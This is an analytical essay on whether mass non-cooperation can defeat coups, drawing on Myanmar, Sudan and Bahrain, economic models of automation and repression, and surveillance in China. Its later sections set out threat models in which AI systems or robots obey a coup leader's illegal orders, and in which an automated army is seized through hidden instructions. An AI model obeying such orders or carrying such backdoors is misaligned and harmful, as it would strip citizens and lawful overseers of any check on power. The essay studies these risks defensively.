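Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement is the strongest evidence against the theory that refusal defeats coups. People began refusing to cooperate within a day of the coup, hundreds of thousands of civil servants joined, and many held out for years, but the general who led the coup is now the country's president.

The army seized power on February 1, 2021, the day a newly elected parliament was due to meet. Aung San Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy, had won the election easily, and the army alleged fraud. Soldiers arrested Suu Kyi, President Win Myint and other party leaders before dawn, and a vice-president chosen by the army declared a state of emergency. The next day Min Ko Naing, who had led protests in 1988, called for "no recognition and no participation", which is nearly the same as Sharp and Jenkins's two principles.

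### Who stopped work?

Staff at about forty hospitals, medical institutes and COVID-19 testing centers announced a strike the day after the coup. Teachers, railway workers, bank employees and local officials followed. Most of the figures below come from New Mandala's *The Centrality of the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM) in Myanmar’s Post-Coup Era* (2021), and those for tax and electricity staff from the Dutch union federation FNV's *Myanmar Workers Rights Violation*.

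| Group | Extent of refusal in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Health staff | More than 110 public hospitals and health departments within two days |
| University staff | 60 percent of 35,000 by early May |
| School staff | 27 percent of 450,000 by early May |
| Pupils | About 90 percent of 9 million did not enroll for the new school year |
| Local administrators | Up to 100 percent of ward offices in some townships of Yangon and Mandalay |
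| Tax staff | About 1,000 |
| Yangon electricity workers | 1,847 |

The strikes shut the railways, international airports, border trade and the banking system. Three weeks after the coup, TRT World's *Consistent anti-coup rallies leave Myanmar's junta outclassed* reported that the junta could not collect taxes without its civil servants. The Star's *100 days in power Myanmar junta holds pretense of control* (2021) reported that public schools were also beginning to collapse 100 days after the coup.

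In August 2021 the National Unity Government, a parallel government that opponents of the coup had formed in April, said that more than 410,000 of about a million civil servants were on strike. It had reason to give a high figure, but the closed banks and idle trains leave little doubt that the strike was enormous. The Independent Research Network's *Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement* (2022), based on more than forty interviews, cites an estimate that over 150,000 strikers had returned to work by October 2022. If both figures are right, about 260,000 were still on strike twenty months after the coup. The parallel government had 350,000 strikers on its register in September 2022, but some of them may have already returned to work.

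The strike also hurt the public. A severe wave of COVID-19 arrived in June 2021, when state hospitals were shut or short of staff. Striking doctors treated patients in private clinics and at home, but the army tracked oxygen sales to find the clinics and arrested the doctors. Some health workers returned to their hospitals because of the outbreak. The Independent Research Network found that very few people inside the country criticized the strikers and most blamed the army.

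### How the army held on

The army had spent decades making itself independent of the people it ruled. *The Myanmar Military's Institutional Resilience*, a 2024 analysis from the United States Institute of Peace, calls it a "state within a state" with businesses in virtually every part of the economy. Senior commanders grew rich from the regions they controlled. Soldiers' families live in military compounds, and their children attend military schools or travel to outside ones in army trucks, according to The Business Post's *Military unity under unprecedented pressure in Myanmar* (2021). The army pays soldiers through a bank it owns, so strikes at other banks did not necessarily stop their pay.

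This way of life also makes soldiers easy to watch. In DW's *Myanmar defectors reveal junta's grip on soldiers' lives*, defectors said that soldiers had to hand over their Facebook passwords. USIP reports that commanders hold the families of front-line soldiers hostage in barracks, pay wages to the families instead of the soldiers, and punish families when a soldier defects. Frequent transfers make it hard for officers to plot together.

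The junta got foreign currency from sources that strikers could not easily block. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions Myanmar Junta’s Gas Revenue* (2023) put the junta's income from natural gas at more than $1 billion a year. The main fields are offshore, so this income hardly depends on how much territory the army holds, as the NATO Association of Canada points out. The army needs dollars for weapons because China and Russia will not accept Myanmar's currency for ammunition, according to an interview published by the Burmese news outlet DVB.

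The junta later found another source of dollars in citizens working abroad. Since 2024, migrant workers have had to send a quarter of their income home through official banks or risk losing their passports. The Star's *Myanmar junta’s forced remittance rules pull in US$5.6bil* (2026) cites finance ministry data showing $5.6 billion in remittances in 2025, up from $670 million in 2022. The World Bank's figure for the 2024–25 fiscal year was only $2.1 billion. By either figure, the government now relies heavily on these workers' earnings, but it controls the passports they need to keep working.

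The junta punished refusal severely. By late May 2021 it had suspended more than 145,000 teachers and university staff. It evicted about 1,000 railway workers and their families from public housing, charged at least 600 health workers, and told private hospitals not to hire strikers. By late August the army had killed over 1,000 protesters and bystanders. Soldiers or police sometimes took relatives hostage when they could not find the person they wanted.

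### From strike to civil war

The killings in the spring of 2021 persuaded many opponents that strikes and marches would not be enough. They formed militias called People's Defense Forces, and the parallel government later declared a "defensive war". Older ethnic armed groups, some of which had fought the state for decades, trained and sheltered the new fighters.

Strikers also staffed the parallel government, and the resistance used them to fill some of the gaps that refusal had left in the state's administration. By mid-2021 the parallel government had designated eighteen universities as its own and had about 500 health workers giving free consultations by phone and online. A year later it said more than 40,000 health workers were volunteering for it.

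Myers (2026), in *Misreading Myanmar's War*, estimates that the resistance took half the country from the army between 2021 and 2023. It is hard to say how much the strike contributed. Participation was highest in places such as Chin and Karenni states, where armed groups could protect officials who walked out. A clerk in Chin State may have found it easier to strike because the army was already losing control there.

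The army came closest to breaking after a coalition of ethnic armed groups attacked in October 2023. The research group ISP-Myanmar describes a "ten-month shock" of mass surrenders that lasted until August 2024. The army then recovered by conscripting tens of thousands of people and building up its drone fleet. Myers thinks China mattered most, because it cut off the resistance's supply of weapons and forced two of the strongest armed groups into ceasefires.

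The army held elections in three phases beginning in December 2025, and its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, became president in April 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Myanmar President Details Future Strategy, Rejects ASEAN Peace Plan* (2026) reports that fighting had prevented voting in constituencies across 102 townships, nearly a third of the country's 330. In June, Myers estimated that the resistance still controlled between a third and a half of the country and called the war a stalemate. But by October, DVB's *Surrenders and internal friction reported among resistance ranks in Sagaing Region* (2026) described trouble among fighters in one of the movement's strongholds.

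Foreign governments disagree on whether to accept Min Aung Hlaing. China's premier promised him firm support in June, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier meets Myanmar's president*. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations was still excluding him from its summits five months later, according to Myanmar Now's *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing remains barred from ASEAN summit despite assuming presidency* (2026).

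Some civilian refusal also continues. DVB's *Naypyidaw admits CI boycott as only 15,000 Myanmar migrants apply across Thailand* (2026) describes migrants boycotting a government identity document. Nearly six years after the coup, its leaders still hold the capital and most large cities but have not fully consolidated power.

### Sudan after October 2021

Sudan's generals had fewer resources than Myanmar's, and similar resistance obstructed them more. On October 25, 2021, the army commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, arrested Prime Minister Abdalla Hamdok and ended the power-sharing arrangement that followed the fall of the dictator Omar al-Bashir in 2019. Burhan's partner, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, led the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary army with its own gold business.

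Sudan's neighborhood resistance committees, which had helped bring down Bashir, organized marches and blocked streets. Doctors, teachers and other workers went on strike. The United States and the World Bank suspended aid. After four weeks the generals reinstated Hamdok under a deal that left them in charge, but the committees rejected it. Their slogan was "no negotiation, no partnership, no legitimacy", which is close to Sharp's rule against compromise. Hamdok resigned in January 2022, and the generals never found another civilian prime minister the protesters would accept. Security forces killed more than 100 protesters in the first year or so.

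In December 2022 the generals signed an outline agreement with some civilian parties to restore civilian government. It would have merged Dagalo's forces into the army, but he and Burhan disagreed about how quickly this should happen and who would command the merged force. Their troops went to war on April 15, 2023.

Refusal in Sudan denied the coup leaders a stable civilian government and helped push them into negotiations. But the two leaders kept their soldiers and money, so refusal did not remove them. The pressure for a deal may have made them fight each other sooner, but a country with two rival armies was already in danger of civil war. Sudan also shows that a split among armed men helps civilians only if one side is willing to restore the lawful government.

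### Did the army depend too little on the strikers?

One explanation is that the strikers in Myanmar withheld work the army could do without. More than 200,000 of the 350,000 registered strikers worked for the education ministry. Empty schools badly harmed the country, but they did not stop air strikes, and the government saved the wages of the teachers it dismissed.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the junta plainly wanted its officials back. State media published orders to return to work almost daily, and soldiers forced doctors into hospitals under threat of violence. The army also needed people to process foreign payments and import fuel. But most of the people who could have stopped the gas income were outside the country. Progressive Voice's *Urgent Action Required to Sever the Junta’s Financial Lifeline* (2026) reports that Thai companies, some linked to the Thai state,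 still play a major role in producing the gas.

If success depends on how much the army needs the strikers, even a strike by most of the civil service should fail against an army with export income, its own bank and willing foreign suppliers. Refusal should work better where soldiers' pay comes from taxes that civilians collect. Kapp's failure to get money from the central bank fits this prediction. By the same reasoning, a few hundred people in payments, ports and fuel supply may matter more to a defense than 200,000 teachers. Some strikers similarly told the Independent Research Network that the movement should have aimed for "quality over quantity".

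### Did too few soldiers defect?

Min Aung Hlaing already commanded the whole army when he launched the coup, so officers watching one another for signs of a split saw few. In late 2021, Ah Lynn and Kyed estimated that 2,000 soldiers had defected, but found no sign of major divisions in the army (*Defecting soldiers are a significant symbolic blow to Myanmar´s military rule*).

By October 2024, USIP's conservative estimate was 5,800 defectors and 15,000 deserters from the army. A 2023 USIP analysis put the army at about 150,000 people, down from perhaps 200,000 before the coup, so defectors made up only 3 to 4 percent of the army. Few were senior officers. Police defected at a higher rate. New Mandala's *Defection and revolution in Myanmar* counts about 10,000 police defectors, or 12 percent of a force of 84,000. The difference suggests that the army's closed way of life helped keep soldiers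 from defecting, although the riot police also mostly stayed loyal.

At first, the resistance did not make it easy for soldiers to defect. Many people saw soldiers only as killers, and activists published personal details of soldiers' families to shame the soldiers into leaving. The two defectors the Independent Research Network interviewed said they had left because of the violence they saw, not social pressure. Sharp and Jenkins recommend that civilians appeal to soldiers from the first day, but the parallel government did not adopt a formal strategy of encouraging defection until August 23, 2021, almost seven months after the coup.

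Armed resistance had mixed effects on defection. Many early defectors left because they refused to take part in attacks on civilians. But defections by front-line soldiers surged in 2023, when the army was losing battles, and thousands of other soldiers surrendered. This counts against Sharp's claim that soldiers under fire seldom question their orders. Most of these later soldiers seem to have wanted to save their lives rather than change sides, though, and the army could replace them with conscripts. If a group of regional commanders had recognized the elected government in February 2021, they would have been harder to replace.

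This explanation predicts that refusal will work best against a coup by one faction while other commanders are undecided, even in a poor country with little preparation, as in Burkina Faso in 2015. It also predicts that refusal will usually fail against a united high command, however many civilians strike. To judge its chances, a country should find out where soldiers' families live, who pays the soldiers, and whether they mix with civilians.

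### Would money and preparation have changed the result?

Strikers began to run out of money within two months of the coup. By then, a 26-year-old bank employee quoted in Daily Times' *Silent revolution Myanmar workers strike to force junta's hand* had none left. Every striker the Independent Research Network interviewed was struggling to make ends meet, and many did not have enough food. Some were afraid to touch their savings because the army was monitoring bank accounts.

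Supporters tried hard to pay the strikers. A committee of elected legislators gave some of them 50,000 to 100,000 kyat a month, and the parallel government launched an online lottery that aimed to raise 20 billion kyat, with 70 percent for strikers. At the lower rate, supporting 350,000 people would have cost 17.5 billion kyat a month, so the strikers' share would have lasted about 24 days even if the lottery had met its target. By August 2022 only a little over 10,000 people had received money from the lottery, and donors were increasingly giving to armed groups instead.

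The same share, 14 billion kyat, could have paid 5,800 defecting soldiers 100,000 kyat a month for two years. This is a strong argument for selective resistance, in which people who keep their jobs help pay those who refuse. Some strikers who returned to work for the state already did something similar by secretly donating to people still on strike. Others called them "watermelons", green on the outside like an army uniform and red inside like Suu Kyi's party.

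Supporting people locally was also safer than running a large national scheme. An organization in Mon State kept a low profile and supported about 700 teachers and health workers with money from people in the region. Kaung For You, a much larger online school that the parallel government publicly endorsed, employed hundreds of striking teachers until a data breach led to arrests and destroyed it. Pay remains a problem, and Burma News International's *Calls emerge to pay wages for CDM staff involved in interim education* reports demands for regular wages for strikers who teach in the resistance's schools.

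Preparation could also have provided a hidden fund, a list of crucial jobs and somewhere for defectors to take their families. Knowing about strikes did not supply these, although Sharp's methods had been familiar in Myanmar since he wrote *From Dictatorship to Democracy* for Burmese exiles in the 1990s. The elected leaders also had no deputies ready to take over at once. Remaining legislators formed a committee within four days but did not set up the parallel government until April.

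It is doubtful that preparation and a large strike fund would be enough to defeat a coup by an army like Myanmar's. The strike was strongest in February and March 2021, before most people had used up their savings, and the generals did not give way then. More money would have kept more people on strike for longer, but the army could probably have outlasted them unless some of the money had gone into winning over officers.

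## How much can withheld labor do against a largely automated state?

Myanmar's army outlasted the strikers partly because it had income from gas exports that they could not block, but it still depended on its soldiers. Automation could reduce that dependence too. In a largely automated state, machines do most of the policing, fighting, administration and production. If a coup leader controlled the machines, few people could withhold anything he needed. No country is close to this in late 2026. The possibility still matters for civilian-based defense because it would weaken Martin's reply to earlier critics, which was that even the most ruthless rulers need people to do their work.

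### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar share Sharp's premise that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this need spreads power through society. They argue that AI systems more capable than human experts could do all this work while staying loyal to one person.

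One of their scenarios begins during a confrontation with a rival power. The army buys robots that can replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, so the robots may obey him even when he orders something illegal, such as a coup. If civil servants and workers went on strike afterwards, he could replace them with AI systems, and eventually replace his human allies too.

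A coup plotter would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson says that 10 percent of the systems being loyal to the plotter would be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This fits Singh's account, in which plotters win because other officers stay passive. A weapon that stops and waits when the chain of command is in dispute therefore helps whoever moves first, even though it may look safe.

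*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways that security forces restrain a government. A government cannot badly mistreat the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers may overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks. It also breaks the chain of influence that Galtung described, because a conscript's family has nobody to plead with if a machine replaces him.

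Forethought acknowledges that all this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual laborers. If such machines existed and a leader controlled them, the argument would be hard to fault. In Sharp's theory, rulers depend on obedience, and machines that always obey would supply all that a ruler needs.

### What economists' models add

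*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents a formal model of whether automation would make the people who own the machines more willing to repress everyone else. The model has two groups, capital owners and workers. Firms choose which tasks to automate. Some workers then get a chance to revolt, and if enough of them join, they take the owners' capital. Each worker has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is and has to guess what the others will do, much like Singh's officers.

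A worker who stays home keeps a wage, *w*. A worker who joins a successful revolt gains a reward, *b*, which grows with the income from capital. In the model, the regime survives with probability *w*/*b*, which works out as

probability of survival = (1/*β*) × (labor's share of national income / capital's share),

where *β* measures how rewarding a successful revolt is. Suppose *β* is 2. If workers receive 60 percent of national income, the regime has a 75 percent chance of surviving. If automation cuts their share to 40 percent, the chance falls to 33 percent.

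In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a government acting for the owners can respond to the threat of revolt by limiting automation, by taxing incomes to pay for public services, or by repression. Redistribution gets more expensive as automation advances, because workers have less to lose and the owners have more worth taking. Repression costs the same share of output at any level of automation. As capital accumulates, the government therefore eventually prefers repression, unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very expensive.

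The same reasoning can lead owners to back a coup against a democracy that taxes them. When the capital stock is very large, they prefer a coup if the highest tax rate the democracy can impose exceeds

1 − (1 − *χ*)(1 − *R*),

where *R* is the share of output that repression costs and *χ* is the chance that a revolt succeeds anyway. If repression costs 20 percent of output and leaves a 5 percent risk, the threshold is 24 percent.

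The model leaves out strikes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the potential rebels are a tiny part of the workforce, so production hardly changes when they stop work. Their result is therefore about the motive for repression and cannot show whether withheld labor would defeat a coup. They also assume that owners can simply buy repression, although they note that it takes security forces "trained and willing" to suppress protests. Sharp's theory is about whether those forces are willing. Loyal machines would make it more realistic to assume that repression can be bought, and cheaper repression would lower the threshold for a coup. Under the model, automation could also make more people ready to resist by lowering their wages, while making it less effective for them to withhold their labor.

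*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an essay rather than a formal model, reaches a similar conclusion. Elites have always depended on other people's work. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and power partly to avoid riots and strikes, and supported public schools and health care partly because they needed capable workers. Carvalho argues that AI and robots could end this "mutual dependency" and leave elites with no material reason to keep these concessions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

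von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why rulers gave people the vote. Governments that needed mass armies, higher taxes or educated workers often granted political rights in return, and automation could weaken the first and third of these needs. But von Knebel concentrated on transitions that rulers began or helped along, and set revolutions aside. A review that leaves out most cases in which people forced a ruler from power will tend to make rulers' needs look more important than public pressure.

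### Force, administration and production in late 2026

Machines already do much of the watching, targeting and striking in war. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions reports that American forces used the AI model Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in Iran. But soldiers still had to carry out the raid, and people launch, repair and supply most drones.

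A coup leader also has to arrest ministers, guard the broadcasting center and move crowds away from parliament. Drones can kill people in a crowd, but they are poorly suited to arresting them or pushing them back. For now, he still needs soldiers and police, and their refusal can stop him, as it helped to do in Seoul in 2024. This could change quickly in some countries. In the United States, the only rule specific to autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the government could withdraw at any time.

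Administration is easier to automate because most of it happens on computers. AI systems can check forms against rules, search records, write software, draft decrees and answer letters. People still handle unusual cases, inspect buildings, approve payments and control access to the systems.

This would already change the invented finance ministry example described earlier, in which payments staff refused on the second day of the coup to send the colonel's troops a bonus. If software made the payments, the colonel would need only someone with an administrator's password. The clerks would have no chance to refuse, and he might not notice if they stayed home. A tax system that runs without clerks would likewise keep collecting money for whoever controlled the treasury's accounts.

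Automated administration may be less good at finding opponents. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". People who fear punishment hide their views, so the more a government represses them, the less its AI systems can learn from what they say and do. This is a problem for a ruler trying to identify disloyal officers, but it matters less for tasks such as recognizing a face at a checkpoint.

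Production still needs many people, because buildings, pipes and machines differ from place to place and break in unexpected ways. Robots are also expensive. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, a cost that might fall below $1 with mass production. Some of the hardest jobs to automate are in the industries that keep AI running. The times in the table are rough judgments.

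| Work | Why it still needs people | When a refusal would begin to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Operators deal with faults, and crews repair lines and plants in all conditions | Within hours if operators leave, later if only repair crews do |
| Robot and drone maintenance | Mechanics replace batteries, motors and sensors | Within days if the machines are in heavy use |
| Data centers | Technicians replace failed chips, cables and cooling equipment | After weeks, as failures accumulate |
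| Chip supply | Specialist engineers run a small number of very complex factories | After months or years, because installed chips keep working |

Chip workers are the hardest for a coup leader to coerce, because most of them live in other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls American dependence on Taiwan for advanced AI chips a critical vulnerability. But if Taiwanese chip workers refused to work, the coup leader's existing computers would keep running.

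Data centers can also run for some time with little help. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on about 16,000 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant manual intervention. Technicians still had to deal with the broken parts, but a strike by them would have taken a while to stop the work.

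This delay is a serious problem for resisters because a coup is weakest in its first days. A train stops when its driver walks away, but an automated payments system may run for weeks after its engineers leave. The engineers' refusal to work would be more useful in selective resistance, after the coup leaders had consolidated power. In the first days, defenders would need power-plant operators, network administrators and others whose absence has an immediate effect.

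### Fewer people to persuade, and fewer to watch

The minimum staff of a government function is the smallest number of people who can keep it running. An agency with *N* employees and a minimum staff of *m* stops when more than *N* − *m* of them refuse to work. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

| Agency | Staff | Minimum staff | Refusals needed to stop it | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
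| Before automation | 1,000 | 600 | 401 | More than 40 percent |
| After partial automation | 200 | 50 | 151 | More than 75 percent |
| After full automation | 200 | 0 | No number is enough | None |

Partial automation lowers the number of people the resistance has to persuade from 401 to 151, but those people are a much larger share of the staff. If 45 percent of the staff at each agency refuse, the first agency stops, because only 550 people are left. The second carries on with 110, more than twice as many as it needs.

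The ruler's task also becomes easier. Suppose he has $6 million to spend on bonuses for the people he must keep at work. In the first agency he needs 600 people and can offer each $10,000. In the second he needs 50 and can offer each $120,000. He can also investigate 200 people more thoroughly than 1,000, and whoever chose which 200 to keep may have favored loyal people.

The example treats all employees as interchangeable, which is rarely true. Suppose only six of the 200 know how to restart the agency's software after a failure, and a restart requires two of them. If five refuse, the agency will stop at the next serious failure, even if the other 195 employees keep working. An automated agency may have several small groups like this, so a resistance that has identified them could need far fewer than 151 people. But a ruler who identifies the six engineers first can guard them and train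 replacements.

If an agency can run without staff, its employees' refusal to work has no effect on what it does. Their resignations might still influence other people, but they would no longer deprive the ruler of anything he needed to run the agency.

### Oil-funded governments

Oil-funded governments give some idea of what happens when rulers need their citizens' work less. Forethought makes this comparison, as does *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use. Both argue that a government funded by taxes on AI companies rather than workers has less reason to care how its citizens are doing.

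Research on oil gives this some support. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil income lets governments tax people lightly, spend generously and pay for strong security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who controls the revenue, and the same may be true of AI.

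Oil may also support authoritarian rule for reasons largely unrelated to labor. Von Knebel describes the theory that elites fear democracy more when they cannot move their wealth abroad to escape taxes. Oil fields cannot be moved, but AI companies can shift at least some of their profits abroad. This difference weakens the oil comparison as evidence about AI.

*Position* also overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf monarchies have generally given their citizens public jobs, subsidies and free services. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending. Its rulers did not need most citizens' work, but they feared their anger enough to spend money to calm it. In the terms of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, they chose redistribution as well as repression.

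Oil revenue also depends on a minimum number of workers. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million, which deprived the Shah of money and fuel in the months before he fled. Venezuelan oil workers and managers went on strike in December 2002 to force out Hugo Chávez, an elected president. Production collapsed, but Chávez brought in retired staff, soldiers and contractors, dismissed about 18,000 employees and survived. The Shah was losing control of the country and had nobody to replace the strikers. AI could give many more rulers the kind of replacement workforce that Chávez had.

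### Bahrain in 2011

Bahrain's government had oil income and security forces with few ties to the protesters. Most citizens were Shia, but the Sunni royal family kept most of them out of the army and police and recruited many Sunnis from abroad, especially from Pakistan, Yemen, Syria and Jordan. These recruits depended on the government for their jobs and often their residence.

Shortly before protests began on February 14, the king announced a payment of 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, to every Bahraini family, but the protests went ahead. Protesters occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, and by some estimates more than 100,000 people joined the largest march. That was about 8 percent of the population, counting foreign residents, and more than twice Chenoweth's 3.5 percent threshold.

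In mid-March the main union federation called a general strike. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent about 1,500 troops and police, and on March 16 the security forces cleared the roundabout. The federation called off the strike on March 22. Public and private employers dismissed more than 4,000 people for taking part in the protests or the strike.

The strikers could do little to reduce the Bahraini government's income. Much of it came from the offshore Abu Safah field, which Saudi Arabia's state oil company operated and whose revenue the two countries shared. Foreigners also made up roughly three-quarters of the workforce. Many could lose the right to stay in the country if they lost their jobs, so few were likely to join a strike for other people's political rights.

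Bahrain is the best available evidence that a ruler can survive mass refusal by relying on people with no ties to the public. The evidence is imperfect because many Sunni citizens supported the monarchy, and the Saudi troops showed that it would have help if its own forces failed. But those troops mainly guarded important sites. Bahrain's own forces, which did most of the suppressing, obeyed orders as the theory's critics would predict.

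Even foreign recruits want pay and can go home, and some may dislike shooting at unarmed people. A loyal automated force would have none of these weaknesses, so protesters would probably find it harder to influence than Bahrain's police.

### Getting through the period of dependence

A ruler cannot replace an army of people with machines all at once. During the change, he needs engineers to install the systems, officers to test them and officials to teach them the work. These people can refuse to help, or they can tell a newspaper what he is doing. Forethought agrees that full automation will take time, although it expects military competition to speed it up. During this period, a small group of technicians may have more influence than the soldiers the machines are replacing.

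Partial automation also creates new points of failure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could use loyal drones and robots to suppress uprisings, but also how insiders or foreign enemies might take control of an automated army through hidden instructions or a cyberattack. If every robot uses the same software, one flaw may give an attacker the whole army, whereas persuading a battalion to change sides gains only that battalion. This risk could make a ruler hesitate to rely on such a force, but it offers citizens little reassurance, because the person who seizes the robots may be another coup leader.

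Dependence on foreign suppliers is a further weakness. Carvalho suggests that the American AI industry could in effect launch labor strikes in other countries by cutting off their access to its systems. A government that had replaced its tax officials with a foreign company's AI could lose its entire tax workforce in an afternoon. This would be worse for a coup leader than most human strikes. But the company or its government would decide whether to cut off access, and they might prefer to keep doing business with him.

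A coup leader's opponents could also use AI, for example to translate appeals to soldiers, check whether a decree is forged, or find out which offices have stopped obeying. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a group attempting a self-coup could gain a big strategic advantage by controlling very powerful AI and denying similar systems to its opponents. That advantage shrinks if everyone has roughly equal systems. But Davidson counts replacing human helpers with obedient machines as a separate advantage, and equal access would not remove it. A president with obedient robots could still use force against a legislature that had excellent AI advice. Carvalho likewise thinks that cheap AI anybody could run would reduce the power of the leading companies but would not restore elites' dependence on workers.

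*Superintelligence Strategy* raises the idea of giving the public economic leverage like the leverage workers now have because they can withhold labor. But workers have that leverage because employers need them, regardless of the law. A substitute that existed only in law would work only if the government respected it, and a coup leader would have strong reason to cancel it.

A ruler's need for human help while automating the state protects a country best if he is already planning a coup and his helpers suspect it. Governments will more often automate for ordinary reasons. An elected government might replace clerks to save money, and an army might buy robots because a neighbor has them. The engineers would have no reason to refuse, and voters might welcome lower taxes and fewer casualties. Ten years later, a president who wanted to stay in office illegally could inherit a state that needs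 very few people to run it, without having had to ask anyone to build it for that purpose.

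## Does withheld legitimacy matter when machines carry out orders?

A president who inherits a largely automated state may not need most people's work, but they can still refuse to accept his right to rule. Whether that refusal would trouble him depends on what legitimacy does for a ruler. In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) separated power from violence. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. Violence relies on implements, such as guns, and up to a point doesn't need many people. Governments have always had much better weapons than rebels, but the weapons help only while soldiers are willing to use them, and Arendt thought this willingness depended on opinion. Even a tyrant therefore needs helpers, though she allowed one exception, that robot soldiers might let "one man with a push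 button" destroy anyone he pleased.

Arendt did not think a man whose orders were carried out by machines would have power as she defined it, because violence can destroy power but never create it. That is little comfort after a coup, since a coup leader wants obedience, and she also wrote that a gun produces "the most instant and perfect obedience". She was pessimistic about unarmed resistance even against human soldiers, and thought Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre against Stalin or Hitler.

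### What legitimacy does for a ruler

Keeping soldiers obedient is only one of the things legitimacy does, and automation would not affect them all equally.

| What legitimacy does | How it works now | With few human subordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Moves subordinates to obey | A police officer carries out an order because he thinks the minister has the right to give it | Mostly disappears, because machines obey whoever controls them |
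| Helps opponents coordinate | People who agree on which government is lawful know whose calls to follow | Survives, but opponents have less to withhold and are easier to watch |
| Keeps the ruling group together | Associates accept one person as leader and expect the others to do the same | Survives while several people share control |
| Opens foreign money, trade and recognition | Foreign banks and governments deal with the people they consider the government | Survives, because those decisions are made abroad |

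Arendt argued that slave masters were able to rule slaves who outnumbered them because of their solidarity with one another rather than better weapons. A coup leader whose associates each control part of an automated force would need similar solidarity, because a quarrel over succession could set one part of the force against another. If he alone held the controls, he would need much less of it, at least while he was healthy enough to use them.

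Arendt also thought that rule by terror eventually paralyzes a country, because it turns on its own supporters. She believed Stalin's officials relaxed the system after his death because they realized this. Machines do not fear a purge, so an automated government would run less risk of paralysis.

### Do rulers with strong surveillance still seek approval?

*The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) attributes the survival of autocracies to legitimation, repression and co-optation (buying support with benefits). If surveillance made repression effective enough, a ruler might stop seeking legitimacy or buying support.

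China is the best test case because it has about 700 million surveillance cameras, and its leaders still put great effort into winning approval. *Serving the people by controlling them*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, describes a Communist Party that wants vocal support rather than passive compliance and regards suppression as a backstop. Local workers, each assigned to at most a few hundred households, provide services and report suspicious behavior. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) says that Beijing's complaint hotline handled about 25 million requests in 2025. Liang (2024) analyzed more than a million claims on two petition websites and concluded that officials take even complaints that pose no direct threat seriously.

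Other evidence from China suggests that surveillance weakens rulers' efforts to win public goodwill. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) compares counties that completed a police surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, at different times. Counties that had completed it spent more on public security and held more political prisoners than they otherwise would have, and spent less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. Xu's explanation is that rulers normally cannot tell their most determined opponents from the merely dissatisfied, so they buy goodwill from everyone. Once surveillance identifies those opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them.

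Surveillance alone has not removed the Chinese government's wish for approval, but that government still needs hundreds of millions of workers and a vast number of officials and volunteers. Its behavior is therefore little evidence of how a ruler who could do without those people would act. Xu's results suggest that such a ruler would spend less on pleasing them.

### Errors, grievances and misleading calm

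*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, Journal of Democracy, 2026) argues that automated repression will keep making damaging mistakes. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold catches innocent people, who then have a grievance, and a high one misses real opponents.

The arithmetic is difficult because real opponents are rare. In one of their examples, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99 percent accurate. It will catch about 9.9 of the ten, but it will also flag 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is

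9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1 percent.

The police must then investigate 10,000 people or ignore most of the warnings.

China's pandemic health codes show how such a system can anger people. A red code could confine someone at home, and people often got one without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian think grievances like these fed the protests that November, after which Beijing abruptly dropped most of its pandemic controls.

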